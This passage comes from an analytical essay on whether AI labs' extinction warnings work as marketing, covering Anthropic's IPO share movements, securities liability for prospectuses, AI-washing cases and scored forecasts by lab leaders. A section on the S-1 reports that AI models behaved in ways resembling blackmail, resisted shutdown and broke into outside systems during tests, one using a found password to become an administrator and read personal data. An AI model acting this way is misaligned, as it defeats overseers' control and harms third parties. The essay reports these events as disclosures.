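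Scarcity may have helped too. 第一财经's *Anthropic涨超7% 股价创上市以来新高* (2026) put Anthropic's market value at $1.57 trillion when its shares stood at $119.90, which implies about 13.1 billion shares, and the public offering covered only about 9% of them. Anthropic was also the first AI-only company to list, as Tangermann (2026) notes in *Anthropic Stock Sputters After Historic IPO*, so investors who wanted one had no other stock to buy. Sam Altman said that week that demand for AI shares far outstripped supply. He has a reason to say so because he wants to sell OpenAI's shares next year, but with so few Anthropic shares on offer, the most eager buyers would set the price.

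AI shares weren't rising, so a rising sector doesn't explain the higher price. The Nasdaq Composite fell 2.3% on the day of the listing, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Shares Close 17% Above IPO Price After Early Retreat* (2026), and American share indices reached seven-month lows because of worries about AI. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had resigned the week before. Anthropic's shares still closed above their IPO price, though Tangermann points out that the company's $1.3 trillion market value at the end of the day was far below the $2 trillion that people had once expected. There is little evidence that the warnings caused either the rise or the shortfall.

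OpenAI's staff also warned of disaster in September, but that month investors refused to value the company at the $1.5 trillion it wanted. Its revenue growth had stalled while Anthropic's was accelerating. The two labs gave similar warnings, so revenue growth explains their different valuations better than the warnings do. But this compares only two companies, one of which hasn't gone public.

### How the shares have traded since

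| Date (2026) | Anthropic's shares | Rest of the market |
|---|---|---|
| 19 November | Closed at $97.17 | Nasdaq Composite down 2.3% |
| 24 November | Closed at $81.91 after a low of $75.61 | CoreWeave and Nebius, which rent out AI computing power, down about 8% in early trading |
| 27 November | Up 10.98% | Nasdaq Composite up 2.31% |
| 30 November | Up 15.86%, to $106.45 | Nasdaq Composite up 1.45% |
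| 3 December | Up 8.3%, to about $121 | Main American indices mixed |

Anthropic's shares fell below their $83 offer price, as *Anthropic ($ANT) Share Price Falls Below $83 IPO Mark* (Faridi, 2026) reports. Nobody was sure why, according to Inquisitr's *Anthropic shares drop below $83 IPO price in 13% sell-off* (2026). *Anthropic Tumbles 9%, Trades Below IPO Price Despite Canaccord's $135 Target* (Moadel, 2026) describes a fall in other AI shares too, which suggests that much of the drop had little to do with Anthropic. By 3 December the shares had risen by almost half from their close after the fall, to a record. The next morning they reached $124.17, then dropped to $114.44 within minutes, according to 每日经济新闻's *Anthropic股价盘中创上市新高后迅速转跌 跌幅扩大至5.5%* (2026).

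The rise in Anthropic's share price on 30 November looks like the best evidence for the advertising argument. That morning Dario Amodei announced that Anthropic would delay training its next model by at least six weeks to improve safety and security. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the shares rose about 7% when the market opened. Based on the gain reported in *Anthropic Shares Rise 15.86% as U.S. Stocks Finish Higher* (EconoTimes, 2026), the company's value had increased by about $190 billion by the end of the day.

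But other news was also moving the shares. Rumours had spread over the weekend that Anthropic had found a way to break some encryption. On 5 December Anthropic and OpenAI said in a joint statement that each had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet, so investors who bought on the rumour were partly right. Part of Amodei's announcement was already public, since Anthropic had written in its prospectus that it had delayed training a new model for more than a month to guard against theft, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Model-Theft Safeguards Delayed Frontier Training by More Than a Month* (2026).

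The shares had also jumped 11% on the previous trading day, as EconoTimes' *Anthropic Stock Gains 10.98% as U.S. Indexes Rise Friday* (2026) reports, and Amodei had published no essay then. *IPO-Absturz vergessen* (2026) mentions another possible cause of the rise, Anthropic's coming entry into the Nasdaq 100, which will require funds that track the index to buy its shares. Since the shares can move this much without a warning, a large rise on the day of one is weak evidence that the warning caused it.

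### A test that could tell

Economists deal with this problem by studying many events at once. For each one they calculate an abnormal return, the part of a share's movement that the wider market doesn't explain:

abnormal return = actual return − (a + b × market return)

Here *b* measures how much the share price usually moves relative to the market, and *a* is its average movement when the market is flat. If Anthropic's shares usually move twice as much as the Nasdaq (*b* = 2, *a* = 0), the index's 1.45% gain on 30 November accounts for 2.9 points of the 15.86% rise and leaves about 13 points for everything else, including the essay and the rumours.

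To test the advertising argument, a researcher would list the labs' warnings by a fixed rule before looking at any prices, leaving out those that came with a new model or financial results. The researcher would then measure the abnormal return in a short window around each warning, perhaps from half an hour before to two hours after, to limit the effect of unrelated news. They would also do this for bold claims that don't mention danger, as in the experiment on pitches described earlier.

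The study would need two comparison groups. A comparison with the owners of rival labs, such as Alphabet and Meta, would show whether the lab that gave the warning gained on its competitors. A comparison with companies that have little connection to AI would show whether the warning lifted all AI shares, as Singh's account predicts. A study that used only rivals would miss a rise shared by all the labs. Alphabet is an imperfect comparison because Google owns part of Anthropic and sells it computing power.

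A researcher would also need enough warnings to detect an effect. If a warning raised Anthropic's shares by 2%, or about $30 billion in market value, and the shares moved by 6 percentage points on a typical day for unrelated reasons, the researcher would need about 70 warnings to have an 80% chance of detecting the effect. If measuring prices over a shorter window cut the unrelated movement to 2 points, eight would be enough. Anthropic's shares had traded on only eleven days by 4 December, so for now a researcher would have to rely mostly on Alphabet, Meta and SpaceX.

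Even a good study could miss an effect that investors had already taken into account. Amodei has warned about AI for years, so buyers expect it, and another warning from him may move the price very little. A surprising warning, such as Coxon's, would be more informative, but Anthropic was still private when he resigned.

### What the existing studies measure

Several economists have run studies of this kind on news about AI, though not on the labs' own warnings of catastrophe. *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* (Borri, Liu and Tsyvinski, 2026) measures each company's exposure to AI by how closely its shares moved with growth in AI use. Its usage data come from OpenRouter, a service that passes users' requests to more than four hundred AI models. When a leading lab released a model, shares in the most exposed companies outperformed those in the least exposed by 1.7% over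 five days. Adjusting for other known patterns in share prices reduced the difference to 0.9% and made it statistically weaker. News of better AI therefore seems to move share prices.

*AI Agents in Financial Markets* (2026) comes closer to the design above. It compares companies' shares with a control group around three Anthropic announcements in early 2026, from the day before each to the day after. After the February announcement, shares fell most sharply among companies whose revenue it threatened most directly. The March announcement, a report on the labour market, was the closest of the three to a risk warning. After it, shares in companies that sell technology services barely moved on average, while those of financial firms did worse. In February, trading in the control group's shares rose to about twice its normal level, almost as much as for the service companies, so the announcement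 may have affected the controls too, which would make the comparison less reliable. Anthropic wasn't listed at the time, so the results cover the effect of its announcements on other companies, not on its own value.

The most direct evidence on news about AI's dangers in general comes from *Are AI Risks Priced in the U.S. Stock Market?* (Shen, 2026). Shen sorted the topics of 7,787 *Wall Street Journal* articles from 2016 to 2025 into seven kinds of AI risk, then tested whether companies whose shares rise with news about a given risk earn unusual returns. Only the category labeled misinformation gave a reliable result. A portfolio that bought shares in the companies most exposed to it and sold the least exposed earned an extra 0.49% to 0.57% a month.

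The label is misleading because coverage of government policy, such as the passage of the EU's AI Act, drove the peaks in this category. Shen suggests that the affected companies do well when AI policy becomes clearer, and that investors want a higher return for the risk that it stays unclear. This fits Kedrosky's point that some investors worry about how governments will respond to the warnings. Shen's method found no topic that matched the category for AI system failures, which would include a loss of control, so the study can't show how investors respond to talk of extinction.

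Bond prices are another source of evidence. People have less reason to save if they expect AI to kill everyone soon or to make everyone rich, so either belief should push long-term interest rates up. The economists Isaiah Andrews and Maryam Farboodi found in 2025 that long-term yields fell after major model releases in 2023 and 2024. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025) repeats their analysis and finds that yields moved one way after releases of open models, which anyone can download, and the other way after releases of closed ones. These results give little sign that the leading labs' releases made bond investors more afraid of extinction, and Sarma's answer to Peck suggests the same about lenders in 2026.

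### What warnings have cost

Anthropic's largest known setback came from refusing, in February 2026, to let the American government use its models for any lawful purpose, which would have included mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. President Trump said he had ordered all federal agencies to stop using its technology, and the Department of War labelled the company a supply-chain risk. A district court largely sided with Anthropic in August, but a divided appeals court panel upheld the label in September, and Anthropic has asked the full court to rehear the case. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company says it could suffer "significant reputational harm" however the case ends, and that customers may delay purchases or demand extra protection in their contracts.

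Anthropic's refusal and its warnings come from the same concerns, but a lab could warn about extinction every week and still accept the government's terms. What Anthropic lost by refusing is therefore better evidence that it means what it says about some uses of AI than that warnings are bad for business.

The warnings have brought political attacks, including Sacks's call to stop the listing. They have also given Anthropic's critics in the safety movement a standard to hold it to, making it a more obvious target than a company that had never claimed to be careful. A few days before the listing, a coalition organised by the Center for AI Safety declared that Anthropic was not a safe lab. On the day it listed, more than 100 protesters gathered outside its headquarters to demand a ban on recursive self-improvement, and Coxon spoke to them.

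Warnings can also create legal trouble. DMNews quotes Senator Bernie Sanders describing a lawsuit in which California accuses OpenAI of knowingly building AI models without safeguards. A company that has publicly described a danger will find it hard to claim in court that it didn't know about it. Every lab whose executives signed the 2023 statement on extinction faces this legal risk, whatever their motives.

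Acting on the warnings costs money more directly. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that, besides delaying its next model, Anthropic has paused the general release of new frontier models. It had already moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work, and in November it was moving more than 100 others from the teams that build its models. If the next model would have raised revenue by 10%, a six-week delay would postpone about $800 million of sales at the third quarter's rate. That is less than 1% of the $190 billion that the shares gained on the day of the announcement. The delay would cost much more if a rival used those weeks to overtake Anthropic and win its customers.

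## What labs tell investors when false statements carry liability

A company can owe its shareholders billions of dollars for exaggerating in a prospectus, whereas chief executives are seldom penalized for exaggerating in interviews. If labs inflate their claims to raise money, the claims should be more modest in documents that shareholders can sue over. Anthropic's registration statement is the best place to check this, because the company's staff have written at length about the same subjects elsewhere. The comparison needs care, though, because American law punishes false reassurance far more than needless warning.

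### Who can sue over a prospectus

Section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933 lets people who bought shares in a public offering sue if the registration statement contained a false statement of a material fact when it took effect. They can also sue if it omitted a material fact that SEC rules required or that readers needed in order not to be misled. Buyers don't have to show that the company meant to deceive them, and most don't have to show that they read the document.

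A company that makes such an error has almost no defence. Its directors, the executives who signed the statement and the banks that sold the shares can avoid paying if they prove that they investigated carefully and had good reason to believe the statement was true. Lawyers for several of these parties therefore check every sentence.

Buyers can recover the amount by which the shares' value falls below the offer price, except any part the company shows had another cause. If a false statement in Anthropic's prospectus cut the price from $83 to $60, buyers of the 1.127 billion shares in the offering could claim about $26 billion.

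A fact is material if a reasonable investor would probably consider it important. The Supreme Court said in *Basic v. Levinson* (1988) that courts should weigh the probability of an event that may never happen against the size of its consequences. *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction, the Pentagon* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Amodei has put the chance that AI destroys humanity at 10% to 25%. Even at 10%, the expected loss on a company worth $1.5 trillion is $150 billion, which a court would probably call material. A defence lawyer could reply that extinction would wipe out every other investment too. Before Anthropic filed, State of AI's *Anthropic Spent Five Years Warning That AI Could Kill Us* (2026) noted that competent securities lawyers could argue either side of the materiality question.

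The Supreme Court held in *Omnicare* (2015) that a sincere opinion isn't a false statement of fact merely because it proves wrong, but that it can mislead if the company hides what it knows about the basis for it. If Anthropic had written that it expected to be able to align a superintelligence, and had left out Evan Hubinger's view that the company doesn't yet have a plan, shareholders would have had a good case. It is therefore safer for any lab to offer no such opinion.

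Private pitches and interviews fall under a different provision, the SEC's Rule 10b-5, which covers any statement connected with buying or selling shares. Shareholders who rely on it have to prove that the speaker lied or was reckless. For a private lawsuit, the differences are roughly these:

| Where a company makes a claim | Must investors prove a lie or recklessness? | Special protection for forecasts? |
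|---|---|---|
| Pitch to private investors | Yes | No |
| Prospectus for a first public offering | No | No |
| Reports and interviews once it is listed | Yes | Yes, with suitable warnings |

### Forecasts and boasts

The protection in the last row is a safe harbour that Congress created in 1995. Shareholders generally lose a suit over a forecast if the company labelled it as one and gave meaningful warnings with it about what could make it wrong. They also lose if they can't prove that the speaker knew it was false. Congress limited the safe harbour to companies that already report to the SEC and expressly excluded initial public offerings. Buyers in a first offering have no earlier public reports to check a forecast against, and the company has an unusually strong motive to make an optimistic one.

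The safe harbour also covers spoken forecasts if the executive refers listeners to a written list of risks. Google and Meta have had this protection for years. SpaceX gained it by listing in June and Anthropic by listing in November, so Amodei can now make forecasts to shareholders at less legal risk than he could in October. OpenAI won't have this protection until it lists.

Companies selling shares for the first time can still use an older doctrine called "bespeaks caution", under which judges may dismiss a suit over a forecast if the same document contained specific warnings about it. General warnings are not enough, so lawyers write a separate passage for each risk.

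A third protection covers puffery, which is boasting so vague that no reasonable investor would rely on it. Courts won't award damages for it. In August 2024 a federal judge dismissed a suit by Dogecoin investors over Elon Musk's remarks, in which he had called the cryptocurrency the future currency of Earth and promised to send it to the moon. The judge called such remarks aspirational and said nobody could prove them false.

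Anthropic's prospectus contains language of this kind. Garfinkle (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 embodies all the contradictions of the AI boom*, highlights its promise of an "age of miracles". ABC News' *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk* (2026) quotes Anthropic's stated belief that AI will transform the economy more than electricity or the internet did. "Age of miracles" is too vague to prove false, and the second statement is an opinion. Predicting the year in which Claude would outperform Nobel laureates would have been much riskier.

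The law therefore rewards vagueness about the future. An executive who says AGI is in sight, without defining it or giving a date, is nearly immune from liability, unlike one who says a model will do a particular job by a particular quarter. This gives labs a legal reason to make the vague but urgent forecasts that Belsunces Gonçalves attributed to the wish to attract venture capital.

### What a company can say before it lists

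A company may not offer shares to the general public until it has publicly filed its registration statement, and the SEC counts publicity that stirs up interest in the shares as an offer. If a company breaks this rule, which lawyers call "gun-jumping", buyers may be able to demand their money back, and the SEC may make the company delay the offering until the excitement fades. When *Playboy* published an interview with Google's founders just before the company's listing in 2004, Google had to add the interview to its prospectus, which made the company liable for what they had said.

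The company may publish a bare notice of its plans, as Anthropic did on 1 June. It may also sound out large investors in private and keep releasing the ordinary information it gives customers. AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview* explains that the company must publicly file the S-1 and all its confidential drafts at least 15 days before its road show. Anthropic filed publicly on 26 October, so it could have begun its road show as early as 10 November, nine days before trading started.

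Three days after the June notice, Anthropic published *When AI builds itself*, an essay by Marina Favaro and Jack Clark. Fortune (2026) highlighted its claims that Claude now wrote more than 80% of the code Anthropic merged into its systems and that engineers shipped about eight times as much code per quarter as before 2025. The essay also discussed an industry-wide slowdown. Bloomberg's *Global Capitalism Bets It All on AI Future Alarming Voters* (2026) recalled the old accusation that Anthropic engages in "doom marketing".

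If that accusation is right, the essay made the company's shares more attractive before buyers could read its accounts, which the publicity rules exist to prevent. The productivity figures fit that description better than the warnings do, and they are also the part outsiders could most easily check. Anthropic can answer that it had published essays on AI risk for years. The rules make some exceptions for a company's regular communications, though mainly for factual ones meant for customers.

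The rules also make it harder to compare labs by their public statements. A lab that goes quiet before a listing may only be following legal advice, so silence from OpenAI in early 2027 would be weak evidence of any change in its forecasts.

### Companies that overstated their AI

Regulators have begun to punish *AI washing*, which means misleading investors or customers about a company's use of AI or its abilities. The best-known American cases concern small companies:

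| Company | What it claimed | What regulators said was true | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delphia, an investment adviser | Its AI learned from clients' data to predict which companies would do well | It did not have that capability | $225,000 penalty, 2024 |
| Global Predictions, an investment adviser | It was the first "regulated AI financial advisor" and offered expert AI forecasts | Both claims were false or misleading | $175,000 penalty, 2024 |
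| Presto Automation, a restaurant technology company | Its voice system removed the need for staff to take drive-through orders | Most orders needed human help | SEC order without a fine, January 2025 |
| Nate, a shopping app | Its AI completed purchases on any website without human help | Contractors did the work by hand, and the rate of automation was effectively zero | Criminal and SEC fraud charges against its founder, Albert Saniger, April 2025 |

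Nate had raised more than $40 million from private investors, so the case shows that fraud law applies to companies long before they go public. The two charges against Saniger each carry a maximum sentence of 20 years in prison.

All four companies made claims about what their systems could do at the time, which an investigator could check by, for example, counting how many orders a machine had taken. Forecasts are harder to challenge. In June 2025 shareholders sued Apple, accusing it of understating how long it would need to add advanced AI to its Siri assistant, but even that forecast concerned a named product and a period of months. None of the cases involves a frontier lab's prediction of AGI or a company that exaggerated how dangerous its product was. In principle, a lab that knowingly invented a danger to raise its share price would be committing fraud. But a prosecutor would have to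 prove that the lab didn't believe the warning, that the warning was false and that investors had paid more because of it. The evidence so far doesn't establish even that investors have paid more because of such warnings.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, can act on behalf of users as well as investors. It prohibits unfair or deceptive business practices and expects companies to have evidence for factual claims before advertising them. In 2024 it took action against DoNotPay, which sold what it called the world's first robot lawyer without testing whether the service performed as well as a human lawyer. DoNotPay paid $193,000. In 2025 the FTC accused Workado of advertising a detector of AI-written text as 98% accurate when a test found it was right 53% of the time.

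The FTC has since turned to the large labs. CBS News reported in October 2026 that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI for documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy. Axios reported later that month that it was also demanding testimony from Anthropic's executives, and that people at other AI companies had received similar demands. The subpoenas are not a finding of wrongdoing, but their subjects suggest that the labs' greatest legal exposure to consumers comes from claiming that their products are safe. Ortutay (2026) observes in *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* that Anthropic courts business customers by emphasising how careful it is. A customer hacked through Claude would remember those assurances.

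### Anthropic's filing beside its other statements

Ortutay counts 93 pages of risk factors in Anthropic's 335-page S-1. They run to about 69,800 words, according to *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026). Four of the subjects they cover also appear in Anthropic's public writing, so the two can be compared.

The prospectus is milder on extinction. In the sentence journalists quoted most, Anthropic reports that people inside and outside the company have raised concerns that advanced AI could, without proper safeguards, pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Anthropic gives no probability and doesn't say whether it shares the concerns. In September, Hubinger had given a figure and written that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans".

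State of AI was largely right in predicting that the filing would describe the danger as a matter of regulation, reputation and lawsuits. Anthropic names existential risk, but in passages Ortutay quotes, it ties the risks of fast-moving AI to regulatory action and damage to its reputation and business. Nolan found a warning that a catastrophe could be too large for the whole insurance industry to cover. The warning conveys how large a disaster could be, but insurance coverage is also an ordinary concern for shareholders.

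Amodei can be evasive in public too. *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals* (So8res, 2026) criticises an interview he gave to Anderson Cooper in September. So8res is Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which campaigns against building superintelligence. When Cooper asked him whether he earnestly believed that AI could kill all humans, Amodei talked about Coxon's resignation instead. The closest he came to an answer was saying that the chance of things going wrong was "not all that high". If his estimate is still 10% to 25%, most people would call that high. The confidential draft was with the SEC at the time, so Amodei may have been following legal advice, but he may also simply dislike the question.

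The filing and the essays agree more about slowing down than the headlines suggest. Bloomberg described the June essay as suggesting that the world might benefit from a slowdown if other leading developers agreed and someone could enforce it. Fortune described it less carefully as a call for an industry-wide pause. Mowshowitz found the same condition in the prospectus, concluding that Anthropic would give outside evaluators access on its own but would adopt the rest of Amodei's proposals only if the industry did. He also thought that the company played down its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. Five weeks later Anthropic paused the release of its next model without waiting for its rivals, as Nolan reported, so in this case it did more than it had promised in the prospectus.

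The prospectus gives several reasons not to count on such restraint. Anthropic acknowledges that its success depends on having the best models, and that their capabilities may grow faster than it can develop safety measures for them. A company that pauses while its profits are healthy may not do so under pressure. Sharma (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing raises a costly question*, wants investors to check whether the people with the power to stop a release would still use it after a missed revenue target. According to Mowshowitz, those people would be the founders, who hold a special class of share that lets them run the company indefinitely. Together with the employees, they can also overrule the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which is meant to protect Anthropic's public mission. This will make it hard for ordinary shareholders to force the founders to speed up, or for anyone to make them slow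 down. ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026) concludes that the filing leaves the company "wiggle room" on its promise to benefit humanity.

The two kinds of writing differ most on recursive self-improvement. The June essay describes it as a possibility that might increase the risk of humans losing control of AI. In the prospectus, as Mowshowitz reads it, self-improvement is the core of the business plan, and Anthropic says it will lose to its competitors if it doesn't get there. Max Tegmark accused the company of warning about self-improvement in public and boasting of it to investors, but the prospectus is public too. It is also more reliable than an interview, because a lab could face Section 11 claims if it told investors that its business depended on self-improvement without believing it.

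Anthropic also discloses the dangers of the plan to investors. Carpenter (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO statement*, quotes a warning that a flaw in today's models could pass into later ones and grow worse with each version, and another that the company might notice a sharp acceleration only after it had happened. Nolan quotes a passage about Claude's growing role in safety research. Misaligned models doing that research could undermine the work meant to reveal their misalignment.

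Anthropic is most direct about misbehaviour in its own models. It discloses that AI models, including its own, have behaved in ways that resemble blackmail and have tried to resist being shut down. Four of its models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. According to Mills, one of them used a password it had found to become an administrator, then collected more credentials, changed settings and read someone's personal information. Anthropic says it found no evidence that the models were pursuing their own goals or evading oversight. It also says its models have become better at getting round some safety techniques, which may make it harder to measure how well aligned they are.

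Little of this was new to people who follow AI. Anthropic had described blackmail in its tests when it released Claude Opus 4 in 2025, and ABC News had already covered the break-ins. Anthropic disclosed these events plainly partly because they had already happened. In 2021 a federal appeals court allowed shareholders to sue Alphabet for warning that privacy failures might happen without mentioning one the company had already found. A company that knows about a failure should therefore not describe it as only a possibility. Anthropic writes that its safeguards "have been and may in the future again be circumvented".

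### Mild by one standard, extreme by another

Mowshowitz and Mills came to opposite conclusions about Anthropic's 93 pages of risk factors. Mowshowitz thought the company was "downplaying the danger quite a lot". He noted that it mentions existential risk only briefly and in the passive voice, treats aligning AI as a routine engineering matter, and tries to sound as much as possible like a normal business. Mills called them the wildest risk factors in the history of public offerings, and said no other company in modern times had gone to such existential extremes.

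Both can be right because they compare the filing with different things. Mowshowitz compares it with what Anthropic's leaders and researchers say they believe. Someone who thinks there is a 10% chance that a product will kill everyone would normally give that possibility more than 61 words out of 69,800. Mills compares it with other companies' prospectuses, which don't mention the end of humanity. If a chemical company told investors that some of its staff feared its products might kill everyone, it would make headlines, even if the sentence were on page 40.

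The prospectus is also a sales document. In their letter to shareholders, the founders say they founded Anthropic largely to help the world enjoy AI's benefits and avoid its dangers, which makes the danger part of the reason to invest. This supports Seymour's account of how the labs justify themselves, but the founders make the argument in general terms and do not try to frighten anyone.

Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI's risks to investors*, complains that the filing contains little about the risks to people other than investors. He argues that AI companies should have to write a second prospectus for the public. Anthropic does mention some public harms, such as AI concentrating wealth and power or helping authoritarian governments watch their citizens. But SEC rules require companies to disclose only risks that make the shares a speculative or risky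 investment, so Anthropic would not have to include a harm that fell entirely on other people.

### What lawyers put in and leave out

A prospectus is an unreliable guide to what a company believes about its risks, because the law makes omitting a risk far more expensive than disclosing it. Suppose that leaving out a risk that later materialised would cost a company $10 billion, and that including it would cost $10 million in lost demand for the shares. Its lawyers should then include any risk with a chance above one in a thousand. If the prospectus lists extinction, a reader can infer that the company's lawyers didn't think the possibility absurd, but not whether its executives put the chance at 0.2% or 20%.

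Lawyers also remove promises. A promise to stop training if safety tests fail would benefit the public, but it would give shareholders grounds to sue if the company broke it or if it was too vague to keep. The absence of a firm promise to slow down is therefore weaker evidence of Anthropic's intentions than Mowshowitz's reading might suggest. It still matters, because nobody can hold the company to a commitment it didn't make.

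The length of a risk section is also a poor measure of danger. The SEC discourages generic risk factors and requires a summary when the section exceeds 15 pages, but companies go far beyond that length. Quantinuum, which makes quantum computers, used 50,400 words to describe its risks, and nobody accuses it of exaggerating the dangers of its technology. Meta, then a much simpler business, used 15,600 when it listed in 2012.

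SpaceX, which owns xAI, is the closest comparison. Its risk factors filled 38 of more than 250 pages, according to Ortutay, or about 15% of the document, compared with 28% for Anthropic's. Those 38 pages also had to cover rockets and satellites. The difference may reflect the two companies' legal advice, or the fact that Anthropic had already published so much about the dangers of its models that leaving any of it out would have been risky. It doesn't show that SpaceX's leaders worry less about AI, which Musk has been warning about since 2014.

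OpenAI has not published a prospectus, so nobody can yet compare its claims to investors with its claims to everyone else. Anthropic's filing may affect how OpenAI writes its prospectus. Law360's *Anthropic's 'Existential Risks' Warning Sets Stage For AI IPOs* treats the filing's extinction warning as a precedent for later AI listings. Once one lab has warned investors about a danger, a rival selling similar technology will struggle to explain why it thought the same danger unimportant. OpenAI's lawyers may include a similar warning whatever Altman believes, and it will then be less informative than it was in Anthropic's filing.

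A prospectus's details about specific incidents, sums committed and business plans are informative because they come from the company's own knowledge, and the company could face heavy liability for getting them wrong. A lawyer can add a standard paragraph on catastrophic risk to any AI company's filing, but not an account of a model that used a stolen password to take over someone else's system.

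### The senator's letter and the call for a halt

On 27 October, the day after Anthropic filed, Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee, wrote to Amodei that the risks in the prospectus deeply concerned her. *Anthropic一天两被问询 IPO文件引美议员关注* (杨, 2026) summarises the letter. Warren asked whether Anthropic's safety controls were keeping up with its models and how raising money on the stock market would affect the risks. She also asked about commitments the company could not cancel, and how much of its revenue growth came from customers with no investment or financing ties to it. She asked for answers by 3 November.

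Warren's last question matters for judging claims about growth. Microsoft invests in Anthropic and is also one of its largest suppliers and one of its largest customers. SpaceX buys from Anthropic and sells it computing power, in a deal worth up to $120.5 billion by 2029, according to Garfinkle. Sales to such companies are real revenue, but they are weaker evidence of demand than sales to companies with no other financial ties to Anthropic.

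The letter did not delay the listing. DMNews reports that on 18 November, the day before trading began, Warren complained that Anthropic had failed to answer for possible threats to Americans' retirement savings and the financial system, and said that the SEC must protect investors. Warren was using the company's own warning against it, which is one risk of putting the warning in writing.

In September, David Sacks went further and called for a halt to the listing until someone had investigated Coxon's claims. He had spent almost a year accusing Anthropic of using fear to get favourable regulation, so his demand implied that the fears might be real enough to matter to investors, or that Anthropic should have to prove they were.

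SEC staff review whether a filing tells investors what they need to know, and the commission can suspend a registration statement that is materially misleading, but it could not have stopped the sale simply because the product was dangerous. Sacks's demand would have had legal force only if Anthropic had hidden something important about what Coxon described. By the time the prospectus came out, Coxon's accusations had been in the news for seven weeks, and Anthropic had told buyers in its risk factors that people inside the company shared the concern.

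## How labs' forecasts and capability claims have turned out

Nobody can yet say whether Coxon's fears will come true, but many of the labs' other claims named a date or an ability, so outsiders can check them against what happened. If the need for money inflates such claims, AI should arrive later than the labs predicted and do less than they announced, and the gap should be wider at labs that depend on investors than at Google or Meta.

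### Dated forecasts by lab leaders

Several of the quotations below come from *2025 in AI predictions* by the researcher Jessica Taylor, writing as jessicata, who collects forecasts each year and scores the old ones.

| Speaker and date | Forecast | Money raised around then | Result by 5 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Musk, April 2024 | AI "smarter than any one human" around the end of 2025 | xAI, $6 billion, May 2024 | Missed |
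| Altman, January 2025 | "in 2025, we may see the first AI agents 'join the workforce'" | OpenAI, $40 billion, March 2025 | Right for programming, early for most other work |
| Hassabis, January 2025 | AI-designed drugs "hopefully" in clinical trials by the end of the year | Isomorphic Labs, $600 million, March 2025 | Missed; he moved the date to the end of 2026 |
| Amodei, March 2025 | "AI is writing 90 percent of the code" in three to six months | Anthropic, $3.5 billion, a week earlier | Missed |
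| Musk, mid-2025 | Superintelligence: "If it doesn't happen this year, next year for sure" | xAI, $10 billion in debt and shares, July 2025 | Not yet, with 26 days left |
| Hassabis, 2025 | AI that invents its own scientific hypotheses, "probably like 3-5 years away" | None; Google pays for DeepMind | Due 2028 to 2030 |
| OpenAI, November 2025 | In 2026, AI "capable of making very small discoveries" | OpenAI, $122 billion, March 2026 | Much too cautious |
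| Musk, November 2026 | Grok 5 will pass Claude Opus 5.5 within two or three months | None; SpaceX had listed in June | Due early 2027 |

In an April 2024 interview with Nicolai Tangen, who runs Norway's sovereign wealth fund, Musk forecast that AI would soon be smarter than the smartest human. Morris (2024), in *Elon Musk predicts AI will be smarter than humans by next year*, took the deadline to be the end of 2025. HeraldLIVE's *AI will be smarter than smartest human next year, says Tesla’s Musk* (2024) quotes a looser version from the same interview, "probably next year, within two years", which gives him until April 2026. Both dates have passed. jessicata rated the forecast "mostly false", while noting that AI's uneven abilities make it hard to judge. AI has since proved theorems that no mathematician had been able to prove, but it still makes mistakes about pictures that a child would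 not make.

Musk's forecast of superintelligence is easier to check because he defined it as "smarter than any human at anything". His claims about current products have been more accurate than his predicted dates. When he called Grok 4 the smartest AI in the world in July 2025, the testing firm Artificial Analysis ranked it first, until OpenAI released GPT-5 a month later. On 10 November 2026 he admitted that the coming Grok 4.8 was "not as good" as Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, according to the International Business Times UK. By then SpaceX was a listed company, and shareholders could have sued over a false claim about a product far more easily than over his forecast for Grok 5.

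Altman wrote in a blog post on 6 January 2025 that we "may see the first" AI agents join the workforce that year, and in the same post said OpenAI knew how to build AGI (NDTV, *AI Agents In Workforce This Year?*, 2025). The forecast about agents was almost impossible to get wrong, because one agent at one company would satisfy it. He also expected agents to "materially change the output of companies", which is a stronger claim. A year later, in *Why Didn't AI "Join the Workforce" in 2025?*, Cal Newport recalled that OpenAI's product chief, Kevin Weil, had promised a ChatGPT that would fill in paperwork and book hotel rooms. Programmers did start handing whole tasks to agents in 2025, but few other professions did.

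Hassabis runs both DeepMind and Isomorphic Labs, a drug company owned by Google's parent. Only one of his two forecasts has come due, a date for clinical trials that Isomorphic missed. He made that forecast when the company was about to take outside money for the first time. His other forecast requires a system that can "come up with a new Riemann hypothesis", so the proof of the existing one, which mathematicians obtained with AI in November 2026, doesn't count.

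Most of the forecasts in the table came close to a funding round, but the labs raise money so often that this timing is weak evidence of a link. Anthropic announced rounds in March and September 2025 and in February and May 2026. A lab that raises money every six months is never more than three months from a round, and on average it is about six weeks from the nearest one. To show that fundraising drives the forecasts, one would need evidence that they become bolder before a round and more cautious after it.

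### Ninety per cent of the code

Several people have tried to score Amodei's forecast, with different results. He made it on 10 March 2025 in a public interview, which the Council on Foreign Relations published as *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic* (2025). He added that AI might be writing nearly all of the code a year from then. He didn't say whose code he meant or how to count it.

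| Whose code | When | Share written by AI |
|---|---|---|
| New Python functions by American programmers on GitHub | End of 2024 | About a third, with AI support |
| Code merged at Anthropic | Before February 2025 | Low single digits |
| Code merged at Anthropic | October 2025 | About half, by an outside estimate |
| More than 400 companies | Last quarter of 2025 | 24% |
| More than 400 companies | First quarter of 2026 | 27% or 34% |
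| More than 400 companies | Second quarter of 2026 | 52% |
| Code merged at Anthropic | May 2026 | More than 80% |

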